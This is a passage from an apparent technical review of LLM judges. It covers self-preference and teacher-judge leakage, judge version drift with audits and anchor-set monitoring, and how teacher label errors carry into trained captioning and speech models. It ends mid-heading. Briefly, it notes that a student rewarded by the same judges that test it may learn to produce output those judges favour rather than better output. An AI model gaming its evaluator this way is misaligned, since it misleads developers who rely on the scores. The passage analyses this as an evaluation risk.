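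The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% of the time when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 50%, and its win rate under GPT-4o is ten points higher, which is 20% of that average. Li and colleagues do the same calculation for Gemini's student and average the two results.

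With Mistral 7B as the student, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. If the students were evenly matched, each would win 62% of the time when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other did. Leakage between GPT-4o and Llama was about zero, but this doesn't prove that either judge was fair. The score compares the two judges' preferences, which may have been the same.

Switching to a related judge only partly reduced leakage. Leakage was 8.9% when the judges were other models from the teachers' own series (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and 2.8% when they were less closely related models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro). Leakage also grew with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data. Leakage fell to 5.2% when students learned from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers instead of imitating its text.

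When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse, so their bias did not depend on recognising the students. But a small classifier trained to identify which of three students wrote an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the students had learned distinctive patterns. Using another model to rewrite the answers in a neutral style cut leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. In projects like DiaDem, which uses one model family in every role, a student that imitates Gemini's captions may also learn patterns that a Gemini judge scores highly.

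### What remains after controlling for quality

Text studies have gone further in separating bias from quality, and they show that much apparent self-preference is justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but largely because those answers were right. Harmful self-preference was concentrated on questions the judge had itself answered wrongly.

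For open-ended answers, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a panel of three outside models as the standard, and subtracted the panel's win rate for a model from the win rate the model gave itself. Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B, but the panel gave it 54.5%, so its preference for its own answers was not evidence of bias. The much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B gave itself a win rate 41.7 percentage points above the panel's.

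However, a judge can get a result like that just by judging badly. If a small model's answers should win 8% of the time and it picks winners at random, it will give itself 50%, which is 42 points too many. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how much the judge still favoured its own. They then repeated the measurement with the judge's answer replaced by another model's answer that had also lost to the rival. Only the difference between the two measurements counts as self-preference. The table shows their results for open-ended instructions.

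| Judge | Preference for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model did choose almost at random. Larger models choose their own bad answers less often overall but show more favouritism when they do, so the control also reverses the trend. In the earlier experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, the control removed about 90% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the individual results remained statistically significant. Philautia-Eval is less exposed to this problem because a judge that scored at random would be as likely to mark its own captions down as up.

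Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared answers of nearly equal quality. Of their 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three did neither. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both presentation orders 74.1% of the time and comparable answers by other models 43.4% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19.3% and 42.2%.

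These mixed results are hard to reconcile with 12 positive scores out of 12. The models and tasks were different, but how quality was measured may also matter. Yang and colleagues counted two answers as equal if their average scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were within 0.25 points out of ten. If those two judges overrate Claude's answers, the answers counted as equal to Claude's may be better than its own. Claude would then be right to prefer them, but its preference would be counted as bias.

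Human scores avoid that dependence on other models. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected them for 5,364 answers by nine models and fitted an equation of this form:

judge's score = a + b × human score + self bonus + family bonus

The values of a and b account for judges that are stricter than people or spread their scores differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own output a bonus, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own company. The bonuses were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a gap that size can decide which of two leading models ranks higher.

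The same approach works on a table of models grading one another. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. The own-model premium is the average of the self-scores minus the average of all the other scores, in the original units. For the three invented models above, the premium is 3.3 points, the average of one ten-point bonus and two zeros. For the five real models, it was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), so the true premium may be zero.

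The five models did share a preference for model-written text. Each chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77–95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the result bears on its business. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a more recent study published in November, compared judges with both human labels and six unrelated judges, and still found excess preference for the judge's own model or family in most pairings.

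These studies suggest that self-preference is real but usually much smaller than raw win rates imply, and that it varies too much between models for a developer to assume its size or even its direction.

### Averaging it out

Koyama and colleagues propose a remedy called Pomms, a weighted average of several judges. They added models one at a time and set the weights using 26,382 human judgments of captions. The version they analysed most closely combines GPT-4o, InternVL2.5-8B, Eagle2-9B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and DeepSeek-VL2. Without references, it gave InternVL's captions a standardized score of 0.34, compared with 3.03 from InternVL itself. It gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's captions 0.18, compared with 1.84 from Gemini itself.

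Part of this improvement comes from how it is measured. The standardized scores measure how far a judge is from the panel's average, and a combination of five panel members will be close to it. Agreement with people is a better test, and the table gives it as Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Nebula | Flickr8k-Expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 56.1 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o, InternVL and Eagle2 | 56.6 | 62.7 |
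| All five models | 56.4 | 59.0 |

The five-model version matched GPT-4o's agreement with people on Nebula, the dataset that also supplied the training judgments, but scored 2.5 points lower on Flickr8k-Expert. Koyama and colleagues call this performance comparable. The three-model version looks like the better choice, since it beat GPT-4o on both datasets and needs fewer models. Neither version can remove a preference that all its models share, such as the one for model-written text.

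### From image captions to dialogue

Philautia-Eval covers one-sentence captions of still images, and few studies directly test self-preference with sound, video or conversation. In Chiang and colleagues' study of speaking styles, GPT-4o-audio ranked its own speech best, and human listeners and Gemini 2.5 Pro also ranked it best. This agreement gave the researchers reason to trust the top ranking, but GPT-4o-audio may still have scored itself too generously.

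In *The Single-File Test* (2026), Gemini graded videos of web pages without being told which model had built them. It was more lenient than the human rater overall. In all 11 experiments where it rated Gemini's pages higher on overall performance, the human rater agreed. It may have favoured its own pages when grading how well they followed the prompt, but the sample was too small to tell.

*Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet both to produce the training captions and to grade the trained models, which creates a risk of leakage. The researchers repeated the grading with OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, and the main trends held. On one set of videos, for example, one model's relevance score rose from 3.16 before training to 4.45 after preference training. A gain that large is unlikely to be due to Claude's preferences alone.

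The test closest to dialogue is *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026), which used translated conversations in text form. It compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores with those of two neutral judges, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gemini scored its own translations 0.3 points higher than Grok did and 2.4 points lower than DeepSeek did, and the paper concludes that it did not favour itself. But Gemini also scored two weaker systems 10 to 22 points lower than the neutral judges did, so its lead over them was larger when it was the judge. This could be self-preference, but it is more likely that Gemini is harsher on bad translations, because one of the weaker systems was Google's own Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

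Another translation study, *M-GATE* (2026), controlled for quality and found only a small preference for models from the judge's own company. This preference came mainly from the Google judge and was negligible or uncertain in the Anthropic and OpenAI judges. The method could detect only differences between the three judges, so it would miss a bias they all shared.

Comparisons between two outputs of the same model are less affected by self-preference, since a judge's fixed bonus for its own model's work applies to both outputs and cancels out. *Mr.LHDR* (2026) measured how much images helped a research agent, using a judge built on the same base model as the agent. On one measure, the gain was 12.6 points with this judge, compared with a median of 15.0 across ten judges from other companies.

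For dialogue labels, the risk probably depends on the question. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and more on subjective ones, such as writing. A yes-or-no check of who spoke should therefore be less affected by a preference for a certain style than a score from 1 to 5 for a whole caption. The check is just as prone to the beehive problem, though, and a judge from another company will help with that only if it interprets the audio or video differently.

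## What happens when the model is replaced by a newer version?

Measurements of a judge's accuracy or bias apply only to the model version tested, and versions do not last long. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and stopped serving it eight weeks later, on 8 October. Google also shut down Gemini 3 Pro, the judge in the *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report*, in March, the same month the report appeared.

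A judge's score for the same recording or caption can change because the judge samples different tokens on a second run, the provider replaces the model behind an unchanged name, or the developer switches to a newer version.

### Running the same judge twice

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured ordinary run-to-run variation by having 12 language models score 977 Portuguese exam essays three times each. Differences between runs accounted for 7.8% of the variation in scores, and differences in strictness between judges accounted for 16.7%. The temperature setting caused between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variation, depending on the judge. Newer Gemini models no longer have that setting. Their users can average repeated scores instead, but averaging does not remove systematic errors.

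The effect of an upgrade should be compared with how much verdicts vary when the same version is run again. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had language models review about two dozen papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. When the same version reviewed them again, between one and five papers switched between acceptance and rejection. When a later version reviewed them, 15 papers switched for Claude Opus and 17 for Gemini, all from acceptance to rejection.

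### When the provider changes the model

Providers sometimes replace a model without any action by the developer. On 8 October, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The name "gemini-flash-latest" switched to Gemini 3 Flash in January and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. According to Releasebot, requests for Gemini 4 Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, nine weeks after Argon's full release.

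When a provider redirects a request for a retired model to another model, the user still gets a score. Google Cloud typically returns an error instead, which is less convenient but safer because an error can't be mistaken for a score.

Even a date in a model's name does not guarantee a fixed version. In the Google developer forum thread *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer complained that a dated version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had started to write like the current one. A reply confirmed that Google had redirected the dated version.

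A provider can also withdraw a judge in the middle of a project. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it scored a second set in English. Sunkavalli discovered the loss because every judge had to rescore the same 12 essays at intervals, mainly to catch unannounced changes in behaviour.

### The same recordings, three Gemini models

The most direct evidence for audio comes from Sayyad and colleagues at Salesforce, who rescored their 209 voice-agent recordings with Gemini 3.5 Flash and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the same prompts as with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last three columns show how often each model's score was within one point of the average human score.

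| Dimension | People's average | 3.5 Flash average | 3.1 Pro average | 2.5 Flash, within one | 3.5 Flash, within one | 3.1 Pro, within one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accent handling | 4.88 | 4.53 | 4.08 | 92.3% | 95.7% | 76.6% |
| Speech clarity | 4.43 | 4.74 | 4.68 | 90.9% | 94.3% | 86.1% |
| Audio clarity | 4.33 | 4.14 | 2.81 | 89.0% | 82.3% | 34.9% |
| Rhythm and intonation | 3.94 | 3.86 | 3.39 | 67.5% | 92.3% | 67.0% |
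| Names and numbers | 4.71 | 4.57 | 3.91 | 66.5% | 81.8% | 61.2% |
| Sound during interruptions | 3.20 | 3.74 | 3.34 | 60.3% | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Speaking rate | 4.03 | 3.28 | 2.59 | 48.8% | 69.4% | 37.3% |
| Overall fidelity | 4.38 | 4.36 | 3.54 | 43.5% | 74.2% | 52.6% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores were closer to people's than 2.5 Flash's were on seven of the eight dimensions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, nominally the more powerful model, scored audio clarity an average of 1.52 points lower than people did and speaking rate 1.44 points lower. Each model scored each recording only once, but random variation between runs cannot explain gaps this large. Even if a single score typically varied by one point between runs, an average over 209 recordings would vary by only about 0.07 points (1/√209).

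A shift like this could disrupt a working pipeline. Sayyad and colleagues suggest that people check any recording that scores below 4 for audio clarity. With an average of 2.81 on a scale from 1 to 5, at least 39% of recordings must fall below 4, and the true share is probably much higher. Moving to 3.1 Pro could therefore give reviewers far more work even though the calls sounded the same.

The team concludes that the ability to rank recordings carried over to the newer models. The average rank correlation with people across the eight dimensions was 0.10 for 2.5 Flash, 0.18 for 3.5 Flash and 0.17 for 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.16 between people. The newer models did at least as well as 2.5 Flash, although the paper's main count makes 3.5 Flash look slightly worse. It counts the dimensions on which a model's correlation is within 0.07 of the human one, so it leaves out dimensions where the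 model's correlation is well above the human one as well as those where it is well below. 3.5 Flash fell outside this range on four dimensions, and on three of them it agreed with people more than they agreed with one another.

All these correlations are low, however, and they don't show whether the three models rank recordings alike. Two judges can each correlate at 0.2 with human scores and not at all with each other. The result on calibration is much firmer, and the team sensibly recommends checking how close a new model's scores are to human scores before adopting it.

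Using a different judge does not always change the results. In *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026), the researchers had GPT-5.6 Terra repeat 15,444 judgments of Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses to spoken conversations. The two judges agreed on 94.5%, and GPT-5.6 Terra was stricter in 419 cases and more lenient in 429. This balance is good evidence against an overall shift in strictness, but it does not prove the researchers' suggestion that the disagreements were random. They did not run the same judge twice, and two judges can pass the same number of responses while consistently differing on which ones pass.

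A newer version may also keep an old weakness. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* found that models from both the Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 generations judged tone at close to chance level.

### Origin, order and resolution

Most of the evidence on version shift comes from text, including the most detailed account of what can change. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, treat a judge as a measuring function that turns an item x into a score:

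s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is a list of the judge's assessments of separate qualities, which for a caption might include whether the words and the speakers are right. The weights w determine how much each quality counts, b is a constant, and g converts the total into a score on the scale. A new version can change any of these. The invented scores below, out of 10, show how each change would affect five captions.

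| | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 5.2 |
| New judge, origin moved | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 6.2 |
| New judge, order changed | 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 5.2 |
| New judge, resolution collapsed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.2 |

If the origin moves (b), every caption's score rises or falls by about the same amount and the ranking stays the same. The developer can recalibrate, in this case by subtracting one point from each score.

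The new judge may rank the captions in a different order, perhaps because it gives more weight to speakers and less to wording. In that case, no conversion of the old scores can reliably predict the new ones, since two captions with the same old score may get different new ones. The developer then has to rescore the whole collection with the new judge or keep using the old judge.

If the new judge's resolution collapses (g), it gives nearly everything the same score. Recalibration cannot recover the lost differences, so the developer should not deploy it.

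The average rises only in the case that is easiest to fix, so a developer who tracked only the average would miss both serious failures.

### Three upgrades, three results

Zhang and Yang tested three upgrades of open models. Anyone can download and keep the weights of such models, so no provider could change them during the study. The judges scored research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions. Zhang and Yang fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting each set of scores. The table gives the results for the main pool of proposals, with the average shift in standard deviations.

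| Upgrade | Average shift | Rank correlation, old with new | Top 30% replaced | Part beyond rerunning one version | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 12 points | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 39% | 35 points | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 14 points | 86% |

Zhang and Yang classify Qwen's change as mainly a shift of origin, in which scores move up or down by a similar amount. Recalibrating on 40 or more randomly chosen proposals typically removed about three-quarters of the average gap between versions. It did much less for individual proposals, because even a straight-line conversion fitted to the whole pool accounted for less than 8% of the variation in their gaps. Recalibration is therefore safer for averages than for individual scores. Qwen's two versions also agreed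 with each other less than either agreed with itself on a second run, so the ranking of some proposals changed too, which shows that the three classes of change can overlap.

Gemma's average score shifted little, but some scores rose a lot and others fell a lot. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highest. It was also much better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones. The upgrade therefore looks like an improvement, but the developer would still have to rescore everything, because the old and new scores are not comparable.

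Mistral is the clearest failure, since the new version gave 93% of proposals the same score. The upgrade also replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, but this is weaker evidence because running a single Mistral version twice already replaced about 45% of them. The upgrade therefore added only about 14 percentage points of turnover.

The new Mistral model still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so a developer who read the explanations would have had little reason to suspect the scores. When asked only to list defects, the model also found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning restored part of the spread in scores, and the scores did not collapse when the same model judged code reviews. A successful check therefore applies only to the combination of model, prompt and material that was tested.

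To test whether the gap between old and new versions arose because the new ones knew more about the proposals, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal. The gap barely changed, and irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much as relevant ones. The facts came from a model and covered few of the defects that reviewers had found, so better evidence might still narrow the gap.

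### Checking a new judge before using it

Zhang and Yang propose an audit that takes about 200 calls to the judges. It uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of items with trusted human labels. Theirs had 48 proposals, of which 12 were sound, 12 were flawed and 24 were ordinary. The developer checks for the three failures in this order:

1. Resolution has collapsed if more than half the scores have the same value, or if the average scores of sound and flawed items are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart. The developer should not use the new judge.
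2. The order has changed if the two versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself on a second run. The developer should rescore everything or keep the old version.
3. The origin has moved if more than 10% of items cross the pass mark but neither of the other failures has occurred. The developer should recalibrate.

The team chose these thresholds after seeing some of its results, then applied them unchanged to two further pairs of models. For the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the audit recommended recalibration. On a larger pool, recalibrating reduced the share of proposals on the wrong side of the pass mark from 33% to 19%, which is useful but far from a complete fix.

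The anchor set was better at identifying the kind of change than the size of it. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but 0.73 stricter on the larger pool. For Gemma, the anchors overestimated the shift, at 0.30 compared with 0.11 on the pool. A developer should therefore confirm the size of a shift on ordinary material before relying on a correction.

For audio, Salesforce's deliberately damaged recordings could serve as the flawed anchors. The published comparison shows that the origin of 3.1 Pro's scale for audio clarity moved, but it doesn't rule out that its ranking also changed.

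### Stricter or more lenient?

In Sunkavalli's essay study, some newer models graded more strictly than their predecessors and others more leniently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored essays 45 points higher than Sonnet 4 on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 was 19 points stricter than Opus 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than its predecessor, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was 71 points stricter than Llama 3.3. All five changes were larger than chance would explain. Sunkavalli reached every model through Amazon's cloud service, so some of the changes could be due to how Amazon ran the models.

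Correlation with human scores would have been a poor way to detect a shift in scores between versions, because it was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 judges even though their average scores differed by up to 219 points. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions was far more informative. This test would detect the shift at least 86% of the time for four of the five version changes. The fifth, a 19-point shift, needed about 100 essays.

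Recalibrating on 100 essays with human scores usually reduced the average shift from 133 points to 13 or less. Scores for individual essays improved less, with the typical error across all the judges falling from 191 points to 160.

Guo's peer-review study, published in November 2026, found that newer versions were stricter. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an accepting score to 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers, but Opus 5.5 did so for only 10%. For 60 of the papers, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance in either comparison. About 24% of all initial human reviews gave an accepting score, so by that standard the older versions were much too generous and the newer ones too harsh. Telling the judges that about 30% of papers are accepted did not help, and left the two Opus versions 79 percentage points apart on a smaller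 sample.

To find where the change arose, Guo removed the scores and recommendations from each review and had both Opus versions rate the remaining critiques. On 79 papers, the share accepted in the original reviews had fallen by 51 points, which Guo divides into three parts:

- Replacing the old version's critiques with the new version's lowered the share by 35 points.
- Having the new version rate the same critiques raised it by 14 points.
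- The remaining 30-point fall came from how each version's original verdict compared with its own critique. Opus 4.6 accepted 65% of papers when it reviewed them but only 28% when it rated its own critiques. For Opus 5.5 the figures were 14% and 7%.

Much of the change happened before the judge chose a score. In critiques rewritten to remove evaluative wording, Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked a sample of these weaknesses against the papers and found most of them supported for both versions.

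The upgrade changed rankings less than scores. The two Opus versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for repeat runs of a single version. When each version selected its own top 30%, the two agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, up from 32 with their raw verdicts. A developer who keeps only the best captions for training could likewise select a fixed share instead of everything above a fixed score.

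### Has the system changed, or its judge?

Developers also use judges to monitor a system after release. If the system's average score falls, the system may have become worse, or the judge may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these explanations with a human-labelled anchor set that the current judge keeps rescoring alongside new material. The anchor items and their human scores stay fixed, so any change in the judge's scores for them must come from the judge rather than the system.

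It is hard to tell a real change in scores from noise. A common method tests for a change after every new score, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. The risk grows with each test, and the method raised an alarm in 75% of Li's simulations in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets. A running total starts at 1, and each anchor score multiplies it by

1 + λ(q − g)

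Here g is the gap between the judge's score and the human score, rescaled so that 0.5 means they agree, q is the original judge's average gap, and λ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier results. If the judge has not changed, the total is not expected to grow, and it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Li's main test checked for movement in both directions on five quality criteria, which makes ten totals. Raising an alarm when any of them reaches 100 keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

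For example, suppose q is 0.5 and a new judge scores every anchor 0.2 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. After rescaling, g is 0.4. With λ set to 1, each anchor multiplies the total by 1.1, so the total passes 100 at the 49th anchor. If the judge rescores one anchor for every five new items, this happens after 245 new items.

A separate monitor tracks scores on the new items and raises an alarm when they fall. A stricter judge also lowers these scores, so this alarm may come before the anchors trigger one. Li therefore waits for a set number of items, called the guard window, before deciding the cause. Li attributes the drop to a change in the judge if the anchors also trigger an alarm by the end of the window, and to a change in the system if they do not.

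Li tested the method on written chatbot answers and summaries. With 200 anchors and one anchor rescored for every five items, the method detected the change from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 items, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each. The method could not have wrongly attributed this version change to the system, because Gemini 3.5 Flash generally gave higher scores and the monitor detects only falling scores.

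A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered the scores. With a guard window of 300 items, the method correctly detected that the judge had changed in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. The system had also become worse in half of these runs, but Li's rule reports only the judge change when the alarms for the judge and the system are both raised in time. A developer who gets this result still has to check the system with a judge whose standard is known.

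The method should work for sound if people can agree on scores for the anchors. A change like the one at Salesforce would be relatively easy to catch. The average score for audio clarity fell by at least 1.2 points out of 5 between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro, or 0.3 on Li's 0-to-1 scale. That is about four times the largest shift in Li's test of a real version change.

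## What do label and judge errors do to the model trained on them?

Supervised fine-tuning fits one set of weights to all the labels, so a student model mostly learns patterns that recur across many clips. Whether it learns an error therefore depends more on whether the error follows a pattern than on how common the error is.

### Random and systematic errors

Two sets of training captions could each name the wrong speaker on 15% of lines. In the first set, the errors are random. In the second, off-screen speakers say 15% of the lines, and the annotator model attributes every one of those lines to someone visible.

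In the first set, 85% of lines of every kind have the right speaker, so a student with enough data learns to give the right speaker a probability of about 85%. If it always picks the most likely answer, it will be right every time, but if it samples from its probabilities, it will name the wrong speaker about 15% of the time. In the second set, every off-screen line has the wrong speaker, so the student learns the rule that best fits the labels, which is that whoever is on screen is speaking, and gets every off-screen line wrong.

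More data helps only with random errors, as does repeating a request. If the student in effect takes a majority vote among the labels of similar clips, random errors make the majority wrong 2.7% of the time with five clips and about one time in 60,000 with 25.

Testing the students on new labels from the same teacher would rank them in the wrong order:

| Errors in the training labels | Student names the true speaker | Student agrees with the teacher's labels |
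|---|---|---|
| 15% of lines, at random | 100% | 85% |
| All off-screen lines (15%) | 85% | 100% |

In practice, a student model trained on few clips, or on many passes over them, can memorise random errors too. Errors that look random to a developer may also follow a pattern that the student can detect, for example if the teacher usually misattributes one-syllable answers.

Results from Ji and colleagues suggest that some of Gemini's errors average out in training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, DiaCap-E2E scored 70.6 for speakers and 79.0 for words on clips with blurred subtitles, compared with 69.2 and 76.6 for the Gemini 3.1 Pro pipeline that labelled its training clips. DiaCap-E2E also had the existing abilities of its base model, Qwen3-Omni, and received four frames per second, so averaging may not explain the whole gain.

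### Errors that speech recognisers pass on

Speech recognition offers more direct evidence of inherited errors, because developers have long trained recognisers on other recognisers' transcripts. Lin, Li Liang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pseudo2Real*, using small versions of Whisper and English spoken in ten African accents. In one training recording, the teacher transcribed "survived" as "as a vif". The student trained on its transcripts then transcribed "survives" as "is a vice" in a different sentence, although it had transcribed that word correctly before training.

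The team's main experiment is a better test of where the mistakes came from than a single example can be. They trained one copy of Whisper on human transcripts of recordings in five accents, and another on the teacher's transcripts of the same recordings. They then subtracted the second copy's weights from the first's, scaled down the difference, and added it as a correction to a student trained on the teacher's transcripts of the other five accents. If the teacher's errors had no pattern in common across accents, the correction should not have helped much. The team also repeated the experiment with the two groups of accents swapped, and the table gives the average word error rates.

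| Training for the new accents | Whisper Tiny | Whisper Small |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's transcripts | 89.3% | 47.2% |
| Teacher's transcripts, low-confidence ones removed | 88.7% | 48.8% |
| Teacher's transcripts, plus the correction | 57.7% | 45.0% |
| Human transcripts | 62.6% | 41.0% |

For Whisper Tiny, the corrected student beat the one trained on human transcripts, so the correction must do more than undo the teacher's errors. Part of the extra benefit seems to be that the model inserts fewer words that nobody said. The result for Whisper Small is easier to interpret. Although the correction made results on the Hausa accent much worse (from 58.2% to 78.0%), it closed 2.2 points of the 6.2-point gap between training on teacher transcripts and training on human ones, so some of the teacher's errors seem to follow a pattern across accents. Removing the transcripts in which the teacher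 had least confidence hardly helped, which fits with the teacher making many of these errors confidently.

Filtering training labels can also hide a fault without fixing it. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) found that Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of silent clips and 97.0% of clips with only music. Developers have trained several newer speech recognisers on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out poor or invented ones. Zolkepli argues that this removes the evidence of the fault but leaves the new model with almost no clips whose correct transcript is empty, so it never learns when to write nothing. The argument is plausible, but none of the five models in the paper's benchmark was trained on filtered Whisper transcripts.

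The benchmark shows what happens when developers add only the missing examples. A Malay version of Whisper, trained partly on clips without speech, wrote words for 16.7% of the silent clips, compared with 59.5% for its base model. However, it had learned to write less even when someone was speaking, so it recovered only 41.1% of short phrases, down from 68.0%.

Zolkepli then fine-tuned large-v3 with and without 22,845 extra clips, in which a synthetic voice says phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". Across 33 pairs of training runs, the extra clips improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32 pairs and reduced invented words in 31. They also cut the share of empty labels from 77% to 47%, so the gains may come as much from a better balance of empty and non-empty labels as from the phrases. Correcting speaker labels carries a similar risk of imbalance, because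 a student model may start to place too many voices off screen if all the corrections it receives are off-screen examples.

### What DiaDem learned from Gemini and from people

Chen and colleagues tested DiaDem after each stage of training and trained versions with one part changed. These ablations help separate the effect of Gemini's labels from that of the later reinforcement learning. The last column shows the total of missed and invented events in captions on the video-SALMONN-2 test.

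| Model | Speakers (REF) | Words (ASR) | Missed or invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVoCaDO, the starting model | 38.7 | 51.7 | 37.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 59.3 | 74.0 | 42.0% |
| After reinforcement learning (DiaDem) | 65.9 | 79.3 | 36.5% |
| Same, without the dialogue reward | 60.1 | 74.3 | 37.0% |
| Same, with AVoCaDO's dialogue reward | 63.7 | 77.2 | 37.1% |
| Fine-tuning that adds the human labels, no reinforcement learning | 59.2 | 73.6 | 42.4% |
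| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.6 | 74.8 | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1 | 71.0 | 35.6% |

Imitating Gemini's labels produced about three-quarters of the student's total gain for speakers and four-fifths for words. The student then scored just below Gemini 2.5 Pro on words and 4.3 points below it on speakers. However, the labels combined Gemini 2.5 Pro's words with Gemini 3 Pro's speakers, and the paper gives no score for the combination. Gemini 3 Pro's scores imply that it names the right speaker for about 89% of matched lines. If so, the combined labels would score about 66 for speakers (0.89 × 74.8). By this estimate, the student was 7 points below the combined labels on speakers after imitation, and the finished DiaDem only matched them.

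Imitation also raised the share of missed or invented events to 42.0%, close to the 41.4% that AVoCaDO had before its own reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on new captions overwrote what the model had learned from the earlier rewards.

Reinforcement learning then raised the student's speaker and word scores above those of both Gemini models. Nearly all of the gain came from the dialogue reward, since the scores barely moved without it. Most of the improvement on speakers seems to come from better transcription. Matching more lines would have raised the speaker score by about 4.2 of the 6.6 points even if the student had named the right speaker for the same share of matched lines as before.

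The same human labels did not help when the team turned them into captions for the student to imitate. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gain came mainly from the reward and the staged training rather than extra data. That conclusion is fair, but no version used Gemini's labels as the references in the reward, so the ablations can't show whether the human labeling was necessary.

Training with AVoCaDO's older reward, which made scoring errors because it could not join lines, lowered both of the student's scores by about two points. Part of that difference may arise because the test uses the newer matching method, which favours a student trained with it.

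The test also favours DiaDem in a more important way, because the same Gemini models appear to have graded it both during training and in the final test. The dialogue reward combines the same two scores that the benchmark reports, and the paper names no separate judge for training. A higher score could mean that the captions improved, or that the student learned to write captions that these judges score highly.

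The regrading with Qwen3-VL-32B makes the second explanation less likely. When the judge changed from Gemini to Qwen, DiaDem's lead over the better Gemini model went from 2.3 to 2.1 points for speakers and from 4.5 to 6.8 points for words. But the team did not regrade the version from before reinforcement learning, so the estimate of the gain from that stage still depends on the judge that supplied the reward.

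### Splitting the reward

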